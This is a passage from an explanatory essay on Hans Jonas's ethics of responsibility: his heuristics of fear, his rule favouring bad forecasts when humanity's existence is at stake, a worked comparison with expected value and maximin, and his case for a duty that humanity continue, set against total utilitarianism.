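# Hans Jonas's heuristics of fear and the question of whether democracies can govern dangerous technology

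## Background: why Jonas thought technology required a new ethics

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught for two decades in New York. His best-known book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. It is about what people owe to later generations now that technology has made it possible to ruin those generations' lives through nuclear war, ecological damage or the genetic remaking of human beings.

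Philosophers and political theorists still argue over two claims in the book. The first is that where humanity's existence is at stake, a serious forecast of ruin should outweigh a forecast of benefit. The second is a suspicion that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might enforce the necessary restraint better than a democracy could. Both draw on an older claim, that modern technology has changed human action so deeply that inherited ethics no longer covers it. Jonas (1973) first presented this claim, in *Technology and Responsibility*, to a congress of scholars of religion in 1972, and it became the book's opening chapter.

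### Jonas's life

Jonas took his doctorate at Marburg in 1928 under the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In 1933 Hitler came to power, Heidegger joined the Nazi Party and Jonas left Germany, first for England and then for Palestine. In *Laudatio*, a speech in Jonas's honour, the philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) said that Jonas left knowing that a person who is a citizen nowhere cannot be sure of his human rights either. During the Second World War Jonas volunteered for the British Army, served in its Jewish Brigade and entered Germany with the victors. There he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He moved to Canada in 1949 and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 to 1976.

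Jonas never forgave his teacher, Heidegger. According to the sociologist Daniel Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, Heidegger's lasting lack of remorse troubled Jonas most and made him doubt philosophy itself, because he wondered what genius is worth in someone who lacks the most basic moral and political intuitions. This history makes Jonas an unlikely admirer of dictatorship, and any reading of his remarks on tyranny has to take it into account, though it does not settle what he meant.

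Jonas wrote the book in German after decades of publishing almost entirely in English. He explained in the preface that writing equally well in English took him two or three times as long, and that he was too old and the subject too urgent to spend the extra time.

### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas thought that all previous ethics shared three assumptions: that the basic conditions of human life stay the same, that anyone can therefore work out what is good for human beings without much difficulty, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, does not reach far.

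Jonas took his illustration from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. Man crosses the winter sea, nets the fish, yokes the horse and wears away the Earth with his ploughs year after year, yet the chorus also calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. On Jonas's reading, the Greeks could admire these feats because they thought nature too large to be harmed by them. Ethics applied only in the city, an enclave with laws that people had built within nature. They needed justice in dealing with their neighbours there, but only skill in dealing with the sea.

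Jonas was careful to say that human inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by" the people who made them. He needed the qualification because farmers had exhausted soils and hunters had wiped out species long before modern industry. He was describing how people saw the world, and the ethics that suited that view.

Jonas argued that earlier ethics dealt with the near effects of actions. "Love thy neighbor as thyself", the golden rule and the command never to treat another person merely as a means all concern people living at the same time. Following them requires only everyday knowledge. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, even said that one needs no science to know how to be honest and good. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended results of an act that was well meant, well considered and well done. People could not foresee such results, and mostly had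 too little power to cause large ones.

Jonas's phrase "all previous ethics" is very broad for a short survey, and the reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books wondered whether he had dismissed Aristotle too soon. But Jonas rejected less of earlier ethics than the phrase suggests. He wrote in 1973 that justice, charity and honesty still hold between neighbours, and two decades later he hesitated to say that ethics as a whole needed renewal. His argument depends only on the narrower claim that rules made for short-range action give little guidance once action becomes long-range.

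### What technology changed

The first change Jonas named was the discovery that human beings can damage nature as a whole. People learned this only after they had done harm, and the shock led to the science of ecology. They were now responsible for the entire biosphere because it had come within their power. Jonas also asked whether nature has a claim on people for its own sake, but in 1973 he left that question open.

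The effects of technological action spread across the planet and far into the future, even when its aim is modest and close at hand. They also accumulate. Several generations of drivers measurably change the air with their exhaust, though no single driver does, and the last of them act in a world the first never faced. Past experience therefore becomes a poor guide. Jonas thought that, in the extreme case, this cumulative process could use up the conditions on which it depends.

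Some of the effects are also irreversible, meaning that later generations cannot undo them, whatever they learn or are willing to spend. The extinction of a species is irreversible in this sense, whereas a town can clean a poisoned river. In many other cases, repair is possible in principle but takes centuries. Irreversibility matters to Jonas's argument because it prevents people from dealing with mistakes in the usual way, by noticing and correcting them.

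Jonas thought that foresight had grown but that power had grown faster. In the preface of 1979, he wrote that present foreknowledge, though incomplete, goes far beyond anything earlier ages had. The Claremont reviewer overstated the gap by summarising him as saying that the ability to anticipate results tends to shrink while the ability to act grows. The difference is important because if people really foresaw less and less, forecasts of disaster would be of little use, and so would a rule telling decision-makers to heed them. Jonas drew two duties from this gap. People must learn as much as they can about the consequences of what they do, and they must admit what they do not know and treat that ignorance as a reason for restraint. He called such restraint "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself".

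Human beings have also become objects of technology. Jonas discussed the extension of life, the control of behaviour by drugs or electrodes, and the genetic design of future people. He granted that relieving a mental patient's distress is plainly good, but the same techniques could pass from the clinic to the school or the firm, where they would spare society the trouble of dealing with inconvenient people. He thought people lose some of their dignity each time a mechanism replaces persuasion, even though a society might survive for a very long time in that condition.

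Jonas thought technological expansion was hard to stop because it reinforces itself. Each success creates things that need managing, which calls for more invention, which brings more success and prestige. As he put it, "If nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success." He also saw the agent as collective, since no single inventor or consumer brings about the total result, and he concluded that the new ethics had to take the form of public policy.

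### The imperative and Kant's test

Jonas stated the new duty as an imperative of responsibility, modelled on Kant's categorical imperative. Its positive form is: "Act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of ..." The negative form forbids effects that are "destructive of the future possibility of such life". He also offered a plainer version: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

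Jonas included the word "genuine" because he wanted to protect the integrity of human beings as well as their physical survival. An action that left people contented but incapable of responsibility would violate the imperative even if it killed nobody. This makes the principle broader than a ban on causing extinction, but also harder to apply, because people disagree more about what genuine human life is than about whether anyone is alive.

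Kant's categorical imperative tells a person to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of conduct, that he or she can also will as a law for everyone. A maxim of entering agreements while secretly planning to break them fails this test because it defeats itself when made universal. If everyone followed it, no one would trust agreements, and there would be none left to break.

Kant's question "can I will this?" is a test of logical consistency, and Jonas argued that the end of humanity does not fail it. He saw no contradiction in the idea that the human race might one day cease to exist, and therefore none in the idea that the present generation might secure its happiness through the misery or non-existence of later ones. He added that sacrificing the present for the future is no more contradictory.

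Near the end of his life, Jonas (1994) put the contrast more simply in *Responsabilidad y perplejidad*, an interview printed in the French journal *Esprit*. Kant's test concerns beings who already exist, fellow citizens in a community of reason who act on one another. Kant took it for granted that there would be people in the future. Jonas did not blame him for this, because nobody in the eighteenth century had reason to think that human beings might destroy the conditions of their own existence.

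A Kantian could answer that "everyone" may include people not yet born. A rule of exhausting the soil for one's own harvest fails as a law for all generations, because the second generation would have no fertile soil left. This reply has some force and supports duties towards future people, but it does not show that there must be any. If a generation used everything up and agreed to have no children, it would wrong no successors because there would be none. Jonas wanted his imperative to rule this out. He held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, so he also differs from those who value the future for the total well-being it will contain.

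Jonas's test differs from Kant's in two further ways. Kant asked individuals to imagine everyone adopting their choice, without suggesting that everyone would, while Jonas addressed collective action, whose effects do become general as they add up. Jonas's test also depends on what happens after the choice, so applying it requires forecasts, whereas Kant's is complete at the moment of choice.

The new imperative lacks a proof. Jonas conceded that a person can will the sacrifice of the future good for the present good without contradiction, so consistency supports his principle no better than it supports a duty to posterity in Kant's ethics. He concluded that the duty needed a metaphysical ground.

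### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Jonas regarded preventing war between the great powers as the very first task of responsibility in the atomic age. But he thought a catastrophe that does not come as a single event is harder to avoid. When the German book trade gave him its Peace Prize in 1987, he explained why in his reply to Spaemann's speech.

Jonas thought the harm done by peaceful technology was harder to prevent than nuclear war, though he did not say that pollution would kill more people. Nuclear war would be a sudden and unmistakable misdeed, and people can avoid it by refraining from it. Peaceful technology does its harm gradually and unintentionally, through things that people want and often need. The harm grows as those things succeed, and it arrives after a delay that Jonas described as a period of grace, which shortens as technology advances. People cannot give up technology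 altogether, because humanity needs it to draw its living from nature, so they can choose only how and how much to use it.

His main examples were consumption, pollution and population. He said that rapid population growth alone threatened to overtax the planet's food supply, though he traced that growth to the leap in technological power over the previous two centuries. He laid most of the blame on the rich industrial countries, which had built the system and still consumed most of what it produced. He thought it would be "obscene" to preach conservation to the hungry, although he expected poor countries to contribute at least by limiting births. The rich would have to change how they lived and the economy that served them. Jonas admitted that he did not know how to do this without causing some other disaster, such as mass unemployment, which would frighten people more than the distant evil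 the change was meant to prevent.

Nuclear war and gradual harm pose different political problems. A handful of governments can start a nuclear war, and nearly everyone else wants them not to. With gradual harm, Jonas said, all of us are accomplices and beneficiaries. Restraint then requires a majority to accept limits on itself for the sake of people it will never meet.

### How to decide, and who may decide

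Jonas doubted as early as 1973 that representative government could meet this demand. Public agencies answer to interests that can make themselves felt, and people's rights are respected in practice because their holders can press for them. Future people cannot press for theirs. As Jonas wrote, "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless." By the time they could complain, the culprits would be dead. The resulting tendency of political decisions to favour present people over future ones is commonly called short-termism. On Jonas's account, institutions that respond faithfully to the living will produce it even if voters are not especially greedy and officials are not corrupt.

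Letting somebody else decide would raise the question of legitimacy, which is a government's right to rule and to bind people by its decisions, as distinct from its power to do so. An army can enforce a limit on fuel or births without having any right to impose it. In a democracy, that right comes largely from the consent of the governed, expressed in elections. The unborn can neither give nor withhold consent, so anyone who claims to rule on their behalf is claiming a mandate that nobody has granted.

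The dispute over Jonas has been about two questions ever since: how people should decide when one possible outcome is ruin and the evidence is incomplete, and who may make that decision and enforce it on everyone else. Answering one does not answer the other, because a person can accept that forecasts of ruin deserve extra weight and still insist that only an elected parliament may act on them.

Jonas wrote that before asking what force should represent the future in the present, one has to ask what insight should represent it. In 1973 he admitted that he was stuck on the question of insight. He thought fear could fill this role when a danger was close enough to strike the living, but that it failed with distant dangers, whose beginnings mostly look small and innocent. By 1979 he had come to think that people could learn to fear distant dangers too.

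## Fear as a guide: the argument of 1979

Jonas (1995) uses fear in two ways in the second chapter of *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of his 1979 book. The first, the heuristics of fear, is a method of imagining what we could lose so that we learn what we value and must protect. The second, the priority of the bad prognosis, is a rule for decisions under which serious forecasts of ruin outweigh forecasts of benefit when humanity is at stake.

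Readers often conflate the heuristics of fear with the rule that gives more weight to bad forecasts. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, does so when he writes that Jonas's ethic favours the prophecy of doom by way of the heuristics of fear. But a person can accept either without the other. Someone could learn from a frightening novel how much human freedom matters and still weigh the odds of losing it like any other risk, or apply the rule to a set of forecasts without feeling anything.

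### Learning what matters by imagining its loss

Jonas began by observing that people recognise evil more easily than good. They notice evil without looking for it and disagree about it less, but they can live with something good for years without noticing it. He doubted that anyone had ever praised health without at least having seen sickness. In the same way, people would not know that life is sacred if nobody killed, or what truthfulness is worth if nobody lied. He concluded that "moral philosophy must consult our fears prior to our wishes" (English edition, quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*).

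In an endnote, Jonas describes a father who wants his dinner to taste good and his child to stay healthy. The father feels the first wish every day but may never think of the second while the child is well. If he ranked the two by how strongly he felt them, he would put dinner first. Once he has reason to fear for the child, he knows that he wants the child's health more. Jonas thought moral philosophers had paid too little attention to how fear shows people what they want. Plato and Augustine looked for the good by asking what people desire, and he allowed that this might work for someone who knew everything. Ordinary people have to find out what they desire, and he thought fear was a more reliable guide to this than the wishes they feel.

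Ferguson (2025) points out in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas had in mind an older meaning of "heuristic", from the Greek *heuriskein*, to discover. Fear of this kind reveals what a person cares about. It need not be quick, unlike a heuristic in current psychology, which is a shortcut that gives up some accuracy for speed.

Jonas acknowledged that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and that the opposite of a feared thing is not necessarily the greatest good. He called the heuristics of fear an "extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but not the last. He needed these qualifications because people have also recoiled from things that did them good, such as vaccination, which frightened many people when it was new and still frightens some. Revulsion can show that somebody holds a value, but not that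 the value is sound or that the thing they recoil from threatens it.

### The duty to imagine and the duty to be moved

People learn from sickness and war without trying to. The damage that worried Jonas lies in the future and may resemble nothing in past or present experience, so people have to deliberately imagine it. The first duty in his ethics is to form an idea of technology's distant effects, so that people can learn from imagined evils as they do from experienced ones.

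A person can picture misery three centuries from now and feel nothing, so the second duty is to let oneself be moved by what one has pictured. Jonas explained this duty by a contrast with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who also founded morality on a fear. For Hobbes the greatest evil is violent death. Everybody knows what it is, it is never far away, and people dread it by instinct. They do not instinctively dread the fate of people who do not yet exist, since it threatens neither them nor anyone they love. Jonas asked instead for what the English edition, as Ferguson quotes it, calls a "spiritual sort of fear", which people bring about in themselves by adopting a certain attitude. While Hobbes's fear gives each person a selfish reason to keep the peace, this fear would give the living a reason to make sacrifices that will not benefit them.

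In the last chapter of the book he tied this fear to responsibility, which he defined as care for another being, recognised as a duty. Responsibility starts from the question of what will happen to that being if one does not look after it. He also expected the charge of faint-heartedness and answered that the fear he meant goes together with the hope of averting the evil. He thought that people who avoid fear where there is cause for it are the truly anxious ones.

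Even so, it is odd to tell somebody to feel an emotion. According to Ferguson, people who do so may ordinarily mean that the emotion fits the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. When the climate activist Greta Thunberg told her audience at Davos in 2019 that she wanted them to panic, she seemed to demand more, that they actually feel the fear, and Ferguson finds the same demand in Jonas. This demand appears to break the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, because people do not become afraid by deciding to.

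Ferguson's solution comes from Aristotle, who described fear as a pain or disturbance that arises from imagining a future evil. Aristotle noticed that people do not fear what is very far off, but he also thought that they can sometimes call up images when they wish, and that in fear the imagined thing seems close. On this reading, the duty is to perform acts of imagination that may change what one feels. This makes the demand coherent and fits Jonas's talk of educating oneself to be open to fear, but it also makes the demand weaker. Somebody who honestly imagined the suffering of later generations and stayed calm would have done most of what duty requires. The reading repairs Jonas's argument but probably does not identify its source, since Jonas wrote in his memoirs that Aristotle had not played much of a role in his thinking.

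Fear can be justified without being helpful. In one of Ferguson's examples, a scuba diver in trouble has good reason to panic, but panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely. In Jonas's favour, Ferguson cites psychological research suggesting that negative emotions are better than positive ones at getting people to act on a problem. But Ferguson also cites the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who holds that imagined cases generally move people less than what they see in front of them. Her claim supports Jonas's account of why people neglect the future, but it casts some doubt on his remedy.

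Franzini Tibaldeo understands the heuristics of fear mainly as a way to recover a motive for acting responsibly. On his account of Jonas, technology tempts people to believe, falsely, that they can do whatever they like and that they remain innocent of the results. Fear reconnects power with responsibility. Ferguson places more emphasis on what fear reveals. The second chapter allows both readings, because the first duty concerns knowledge and the second concerns feeling.

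Jonas acknowledged, however, that neither duty can be the foundation of an ethics, because people will recognise them as duties only if they already accept some basic moral principle from which the duties follow. Someone who does not care whether humanity continues, for example, has no reason to imagine its ruin.

### Imagined cases

Long-range forecasts of technology are much harder to make than the technology itself. Jonas argued that the effects on society and the biosphere are too complex for any computer to calculate, that human beings keep surprising one another, and that nobody can predict an invention without already having made it. An engineer can know that a machine will work, but nobody can be as certain what a world full of such machines will be like in a century. People may learn what they need to know only in hindsight.

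Jonas thought that this ignorance did not hinder the search for principles. A thought experiment of the form "if people do this, then that may happen" is enough, because the imagined outcome can reveal a principle even if it never happens. Lawyers and moralists have long used cases to test known rules, a practice called casuistry. Jonas proposed an imaginary casuistry to find rules nobody had needed before. He thought that the more serious science fiction already did this, and gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as his example.

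Jonas only named *Brave New World*, but it is easy to see why he chose it. Huxley's state grows people in bottles, trains them from infancy to like their assigned place, and gives them a drug for low spirits. Most readers are appalled, even though nearly everyone in the novel is content. They are relying on a principle they may never have put into words, that people should be able to judge and choose for themselves even if that makes them less content. A little later in the chapter, without mentioning Huxley, Jonas reached a similar conclusion, that if our technology left later people satisfied but robbed them of human dignity, their lack of complaint would be the gravest charge against us.

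The principle holds however unlikely Huxley's world may be. Jonas said that such cases serve to illustrate, not to prove. A vivid story is therefore no evidence of a real danger, which is the best reason to keep the heuristics of fear separate from the rule for decisions. A government deciding whether to build something does need to know how likely the story is to come true.

### A rule for uncertain forecasts

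Jonas called this application to politics the weakest part of his system. People normally want a lot of certainty before they give up an immediate benefit to prevent a distant harm that will never touch them. If disaster is merely possible, so are other outcomes, and those with an interest in going ahead can choose the most favourable. They can also say that everyone knows too little to sacrifice the known for the unknown, and that there will be time to put things right later.

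Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das "Prinzip Verantwortung" noch aktuell?*, describes how futurology, the academic study of the future, grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s. Ossip Flechtheim and later the Club of Rome were pessimistic, while Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute stressed the opportunities and even made forecasts for the next 200 years.

Jonas took this uncertainty as the reason for a new rule. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a sheet of excerpts for students, reproduces the German wording, in which people should give the prophecy of doom *mehr Gehör*, more of a hearing, than the prophecy of bliss. The Spanish edition has "more credit" here, which might suggest that people should think the bad forecast more likely to be true. The German does not imply this. Jonas wanted the bad forecast to count for more in the decision, even where the good one has equally strong support.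 Nielsen-Sikora quotes the formula he later used, *in dubio pro malo*, or "when in doubt, favour the bad". It adapts the legal maxim that doubt should favour the accused, under which a judge can acquit for lack of proof without believing that the defendant is innocent.

### Why the bad forecast should count for more

Jonas compared an experiment with unknown results to a shot at a target, which can hit in one way and miss in countless ways. People can tolerate many misses for the sake of a rare hit in small matters, but only a few in great matters, and none where the result is irreversible and affects the foundations of the whole human enterprise. Evolution also proceeds by trial and error, but its trials are small and never put everything at risk at once, so it can make innumerable mistakes and slowly select the few successes. Modern technology compresses these tiny steps into a few enormous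 ones, which removes the safety of small trials and leaves too little time to correct errors that are bound to happen and are no longer small.

The comparison with a target applies to shots fired without aiming. Engineers work toward a goal and test what they build, so the comparison does not show that a planned technology is more likely to fail than to succeed. It is more convincing about side effects, which nobody plans, because a random change to a complicated working system is more likely to damage it than improve it. Evolution's record is also less reassuring than Jonas made it sound. Evolution has never put all of life at risk at once, but most species that ever lived are extinct, and humanity is a single species.

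Jonas's next reason was the momentum of technology, which carries developments beyond what anybody wanted or planned. As he put it, we are free to take the first step and become slaves at the second. Corrections therefore grow harder during the time left to make them, so he concluded that people must be watchful at the beginning. He added that possibilities of catastrophe take precedence over hopes only if they are serious and sufficiently founded, rather than pessimistic fantasies.

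Jonas appealed to experience for his claim that we are free to take the first step with a technology but become "slaves" to the steps that follow, though he described no case. The dependence of whole cities on the car is a good example. But "slaves" is too strong, because governments agreed in 1987 to begin phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry found substitutes. Jonas's argument requires only the milder claim that stopping later is usually harder than holding back at the start. That claim is easy to accept, and it is a reason for caution even when nobody's survival is at stake.

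The remaining reason is that evolution has already given humanity something to lose. People in utter misery, like Marx's proletarians with nothing to lose but their chains, might reasonably gamble on any change. Jonas denied that those who want to remake humanity can argue this way, because they trust their own judgement of good and bad, which is itself a product of evolution. If they call that product inadequate, they disqualify themselves as judges, but if they claim to be competent, they concede that the inheritance is good enough to keep. He thought they could escape this dilemma only by claiming no authority and simply playing with whatever is technically possible. He found that attitude consistent, but was sure that nobody would entrust humanity's fate to people who openly declared themselves irresponsible.

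This dilemma proves less than it seems to, because a person can be competent to judge and still have room to improve, just as a short-sighted man can see well enough to know that he needs glasses. The argument does support the claim that nobody can appeal to the human capacity for judgement to justify gambling that capacity away. This claim would apply to extinction and to some attempts to alter human beings, but not to every large technology. Jonas himself distinguished improvements at the edges of human life from the inheritance he wanted to protect.

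At this point he also stopped arguing about odds. He held that the loss of this inheritance would be infinite while any gain would be finite, so there is nothing to weigh. The argument about the target, by contrast, depended entirely on the likelihood of a miss. When critics called him pessimistic for giving more weight to bad forecasts, he replied, reasonably, that the greater pessimists are those who value the world as it is so little that they would risk anything for a possible improvement.

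### What people may stake when they act

Jonas looked for the moral principle behind these reasons by treating action as a kind of bet. Nobody controls all the results of their actions, so everyone who acts puts something at risk.

Strictly speaking, nobody may bet what belongs to someone else. But human affairs are so entangled that nobody could live by this rule, and staying passive does not avoid the problem, because Jonas counted omissions as actions too. He accepted that everyone who acts takes on some guilt towards others, but he ruled out recklessness, such as risking something important for a trivial purpose. People may be careless with their own property, and perhaps even their own lives, but not with other people's. Jonas left the exact limits to judgement in particular cases.

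He then asked whether a person may ever stake everything that others have, including their lives. He thought that nobody may do so for private advantage, or even to save their own life. But he thought a political leader acting for the sake of the people at risk may gamble with the nation's existence in war, if the purpose is to escape a terrible future and not to win a magnificent one. Jonas's reason was that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

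Technology's great ventures fail this condition, he argued, because people undertake them for the sake of progress. In the passage that Gabriel reproduces, Jonas wrote that their purpose is to keep improving on what people have already achieved, not to rescue what exists or remedy what is intolerable. This claim is open to doubt. Supersonic airliners fit the description, but new vaccines and hardier crops do not, because the present is already intolerable for people who are dying of a disease or going hungry. The same project can avert an evil for one person and add to the comforts of another, so whether it meets the condition depends largely on whose present situation is the starting point.

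Jonas had a further argument that does not depend on the motive. A leader who gambles with the nation knows that humanity and a living world will remain if the gamble fails. Such a risk can be defensible only on that assumption, so Jonas held that no leader may save the nation by means that could destroy humanity. The leader, as a trustee, may also presume that the citizens would agree, but nobody can obtain or presume future humanity's agreement to its own non-existence or dehumanisation. Jonas thought the idea of such an agreement almost lunatic, and said that we would have to reject it in any case, because humanity has an unconditional duty to exist (which he had yet to prove). In his view, humanity has no right to suicide, though an individual may perhaps have one.

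From this Jonas drew the axiom that no one may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. In practice, this means giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one. He wrote that a patient might reasonably choose a radical cure that could kill, but that humanity must prefer imperfect palliatives.

Jonas compared his rule with Descartes's method of doubt and Pascal's wager. Descartes, looking for certainty, resolved to treat whatever he could doubt as if it were false. Jonas reversed this by requiring people, when they make decisions, to treat some dangers that are doubtful but possible as if they were certain. Pascal argued that it is rational to give up the brief pleasures of this life for a chance of eternal bliss, because the possible gain is infinite and the loss is small. Jonas objected that even a short life is infinitely more than nothing, so if there is no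 eternity, Pascal's gambler has thrown away the only life there was. Jonas thought his own rule escaped this objection because it forbids any bet that could end in nothingness. He also insisted that the rule is a duty, not a calculation of advantage.

### A worked example

To see how the rule differs from others, suppose that a disease will kill 100 million of the 8 billion people alive. A new technology would save them all, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would kill everyone instead.

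Economists and many philosophers usually choose the option with the highest expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The technology has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving 100 million lives, an expected gain of 99.9 million. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the 7.9 billion people who would otherwise have survived, an expected loss of 7.9 million. The net expected gain is 92 million lives, so someone using this method would go ahead.

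The answer changes if the calculation includes people who would never be born. At these odds, the gamble breaks even at a loss of 99.9 billion lives. If humanity would otherwise have had a trillion more members, the expected loss is about 1,008 million lives, and refusing has the better expected value. A person who gives enough weight to the future can therefore reach Jonas's verdict by calculating expected value, without his rule.

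Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of using the technology is that everyone dies, and the worst outcome of refusing it is that 100 million die, so following maximin means refusing it. Probability plays no part in the rule, so the choice would be the same if the risk of everyone dying were one in a billion.

Jonas's rule also leads to refusal, provided the forecast is serious. The good purpose makes no difference, because he forbade even rescuing a nation by means that could destroy humanity. But his rule differs from maximin. Suppose the worst outcome, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000, were that the technology failed to cure the disease and killed a further 10,000 people. Maximin still leads to refusal, since 100,010,000 deaths are worse than 100 million. Jonas's rule does not apply, because humanity is not at stake, and his remarks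 on risking lives to avert a great evil would allow the attempt.

| Situation | Expected value | Maximin | Jonas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, counting only people now alive | Go ahead | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same risk, counting a trillion future people | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in a billion risk of extinction, counting a trillion future people | Go ahead | Refuse | Unclear |
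| 1 in 1,000 risk of 10,000 extra deaths | Go ahead | Refuse | Go ahead |
| 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction with the technology, 1 in 500 without it | Go ahead | No preference | Unclear |

In the last situation the disease itself might end humanity, and using the technology would halve the total risk. Maximin cannot rank the two options because their worst outcomes are the same. Taken literally, Jonas's axiom forbids using the technology, but it also forbids refusing it, since he counted omissions as actions. He did say that people may try to save something indispensable even at the risk of losing everything, which seems to favour using the technology. But he said this of leaders and nations, and did not explain how it fits with an axiom that allows no exceptions. Choosing the smaller risk would resolve the conflict, but it requires comparing probabilities, which the axiom was supposed to make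 unnecessary. Setting the value of losing humanity at minus infinity does not help either, because both options then have an expected value of minus infinity and cannot be ranked.

The one-in-a-billion case is also unclear because Jonas never settled how credible a forecast must be. When he discussed momentum, he required possibilities of catastrophe to be serious and sufficiently founded. A few pages later, after stating the axiom, he wrote that mere possibilities of this kind are unacceptable risks, and that no opposite possibility makes them more acceptable. The second rule, unlike the first, would let anyone block a technology by telling a coherent story in which it ends humanity. With some ingenuity, a person could tell such a story about most technologies, or about the decision to do without them.

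The first version is much easier to defend. It would let people dismiss far-fetched dangers while still acting on serious ones that nobody can quantify. Jonas mostly had such dangers in mind, and expected value gives little help with them. But somebody then has to separate the serious forecasts from the fantasies, and decide which changes would damage humanity's essence and which would only alter how people live. When Jonas set out the rule, he gave no standard of evidence for these judgments and did not say who should apply one.

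## Why humanity ought to continue

Jonas's rule about bad forecasts depends on the premise that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, which he had so far only asserted. Without this premise, someone could agree that extinction would be terrible and still accept a small risk of it for a large enough benefit.

In 1973 Jonas wondered whether any ethics could restrain modern technology without the idea of the sacred. People who hold something sacred refuse to destroy it whatever they stand to gain, without waiting for reliable forecasts. But Jonas thought religion had lost too much influence to provide this restraint, so he looked for an equally firm prohibition that reason alone could support.

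### From purposes in nature to a duty

Jonas's argument starts from metabolism. A living thing must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings to keep its form, and it dies when the exchange stops, whereas a stone stays a stone without doing anything. Jonas concluded that every organism has at least one purpose, to go on living, though this purpose need not involve thought. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he reasoned that because people really do act for purposes and evolved from simpler organisms, purpose must exist in some weaker form throughout nature. A clock has no purpose of its own, as Tiarsmith (2013) explains in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, because telling the time is its maker's purpose.

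Jonas next claimed that having purposes is better than having none. He granted that any particular purpose may be bad, but held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". He called this an axiom, so he did not claim to derive it from anything else. But he thought that people who deny it run into difficulty. A believer who seeks nirvana, understood as release from all purposes, has made that release a purpose.

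Jonas then argued that whatever is good in itself ought to exist. This becomes a particular person's duty only when they can recognise the good thing and have power over it. Jonas thought, for example, that people must stop killing the great whales. On Tiarsmith's reading, they need not rescue every species that is losing out to its natural competitors, because human power does not threaten those species.

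As far as we know, only human beings can recognise the worth of other living things and choose to protect them. Jonas held that being able to take responsibility is enough to make someone responsible: "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition for the actuality". In the *Esprit* interview, he said that people are responsible at least for ensuring that this capacity does not vanish from the world. Since only human beings have it, humanity must continue.

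### The newborn child

Many philosophers have traced duties to agreements or mutual advantage, but the living can have neither with people who will be born in 300 years. Jonas answered with a duty everyone already recognises. A newborn has promised nothing and can give nothing back, yet its parents owe it care because it will die without them. In a passage Chernilo quotes, Jonas described the care of offspring as "so spontaneous that it needs no invoking the moral law".

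Jonas had already appealed to children in an earlier version of the argument, written in reply to the economist Adolph Lowe. He claimed that economies exist because people need food and have children to provide for, so economic activity must not destroy the possibility of future economic life. Tiarsmith objects that twenty male sailors stranded on an island could divide up the land and trade without any prospect of children. The newborn is a better example because it does not depend on a theory of what economies are for.

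The example shows that some duties do not depend on getting something in return, but it does not establish a duty to bring people into existence, because the newborn is already there and in need. Jonas saw this difference and treated the duty to one's children separately from the duty that there be children at all. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, largely defends Jonas but criticizes him for modelling political responsibility on parenthood without giving an adequate account of sexual reproduction.

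### What the duty protects

Jonas accepted that later people may accuse us if we carelessly spoil the world for them. In a passage that Harper's printed as *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (2007), he wrote that they can blame only their parents for their existence, but can blame distant ancestors for the conditions they live in.

Jonas did not think the complaints future people might make against us were a sufficient basis for ethics. Loewe (2020), in *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad*, gives Jonas's two reasons. A pessimist who expected later lives to be miserable could conclude that it would be better to have no descendants, and people whose humanity we had damaged might be content and make no complaint. Jonas therefore put the duty that humanity exist first and derived the duty to provide decent conditions from it. He said we should judge those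 conditions by what later people will have a duty to be, not by what they will want, so we owe them the ability to be responsible in their turn.

The duty falls on humanity as a whole, so it does not require every individual to have children. It also sets no target for population or happiness. A few hundred million people who could govern themselves and look after the Earth would satisfy it just as well as 50 billion.

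### The difference from total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is the theory that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. It supports one common argument for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority today. Future people may far outnumber those alive now, so most of the well-being at stake could be theirs. Jonas also cared about the far future, but for a reason that leads to different choices.

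Suppose either 10 billion people could live at a well-being level of 80, or 100 billion at a level of 10. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the larger, worse-off population. In Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called the extreme form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion: a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Jonas's duty favours neither population, as long as the people in both are capable of responsibility.

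Now suppose a drug would raise the 10 billion from 80 to 90 but leave them unable to make moral decisions. A utilitarian who equates well-being with happiness would have to recommend the drug, but Jonas would forbid it. They also disagree about how bad extinction would be. A total utilitarian would consider it ten times as bad if it prevented ten trillion happy lives instead of one trillion, while for Jonas the number makes no difference.

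### People who would not otherwise exist

Each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, somebody else would have been born. Parfit (1984) developed *The Non-Identity Problem* from this fact. Large policies affect which people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, everyone in a community will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy.

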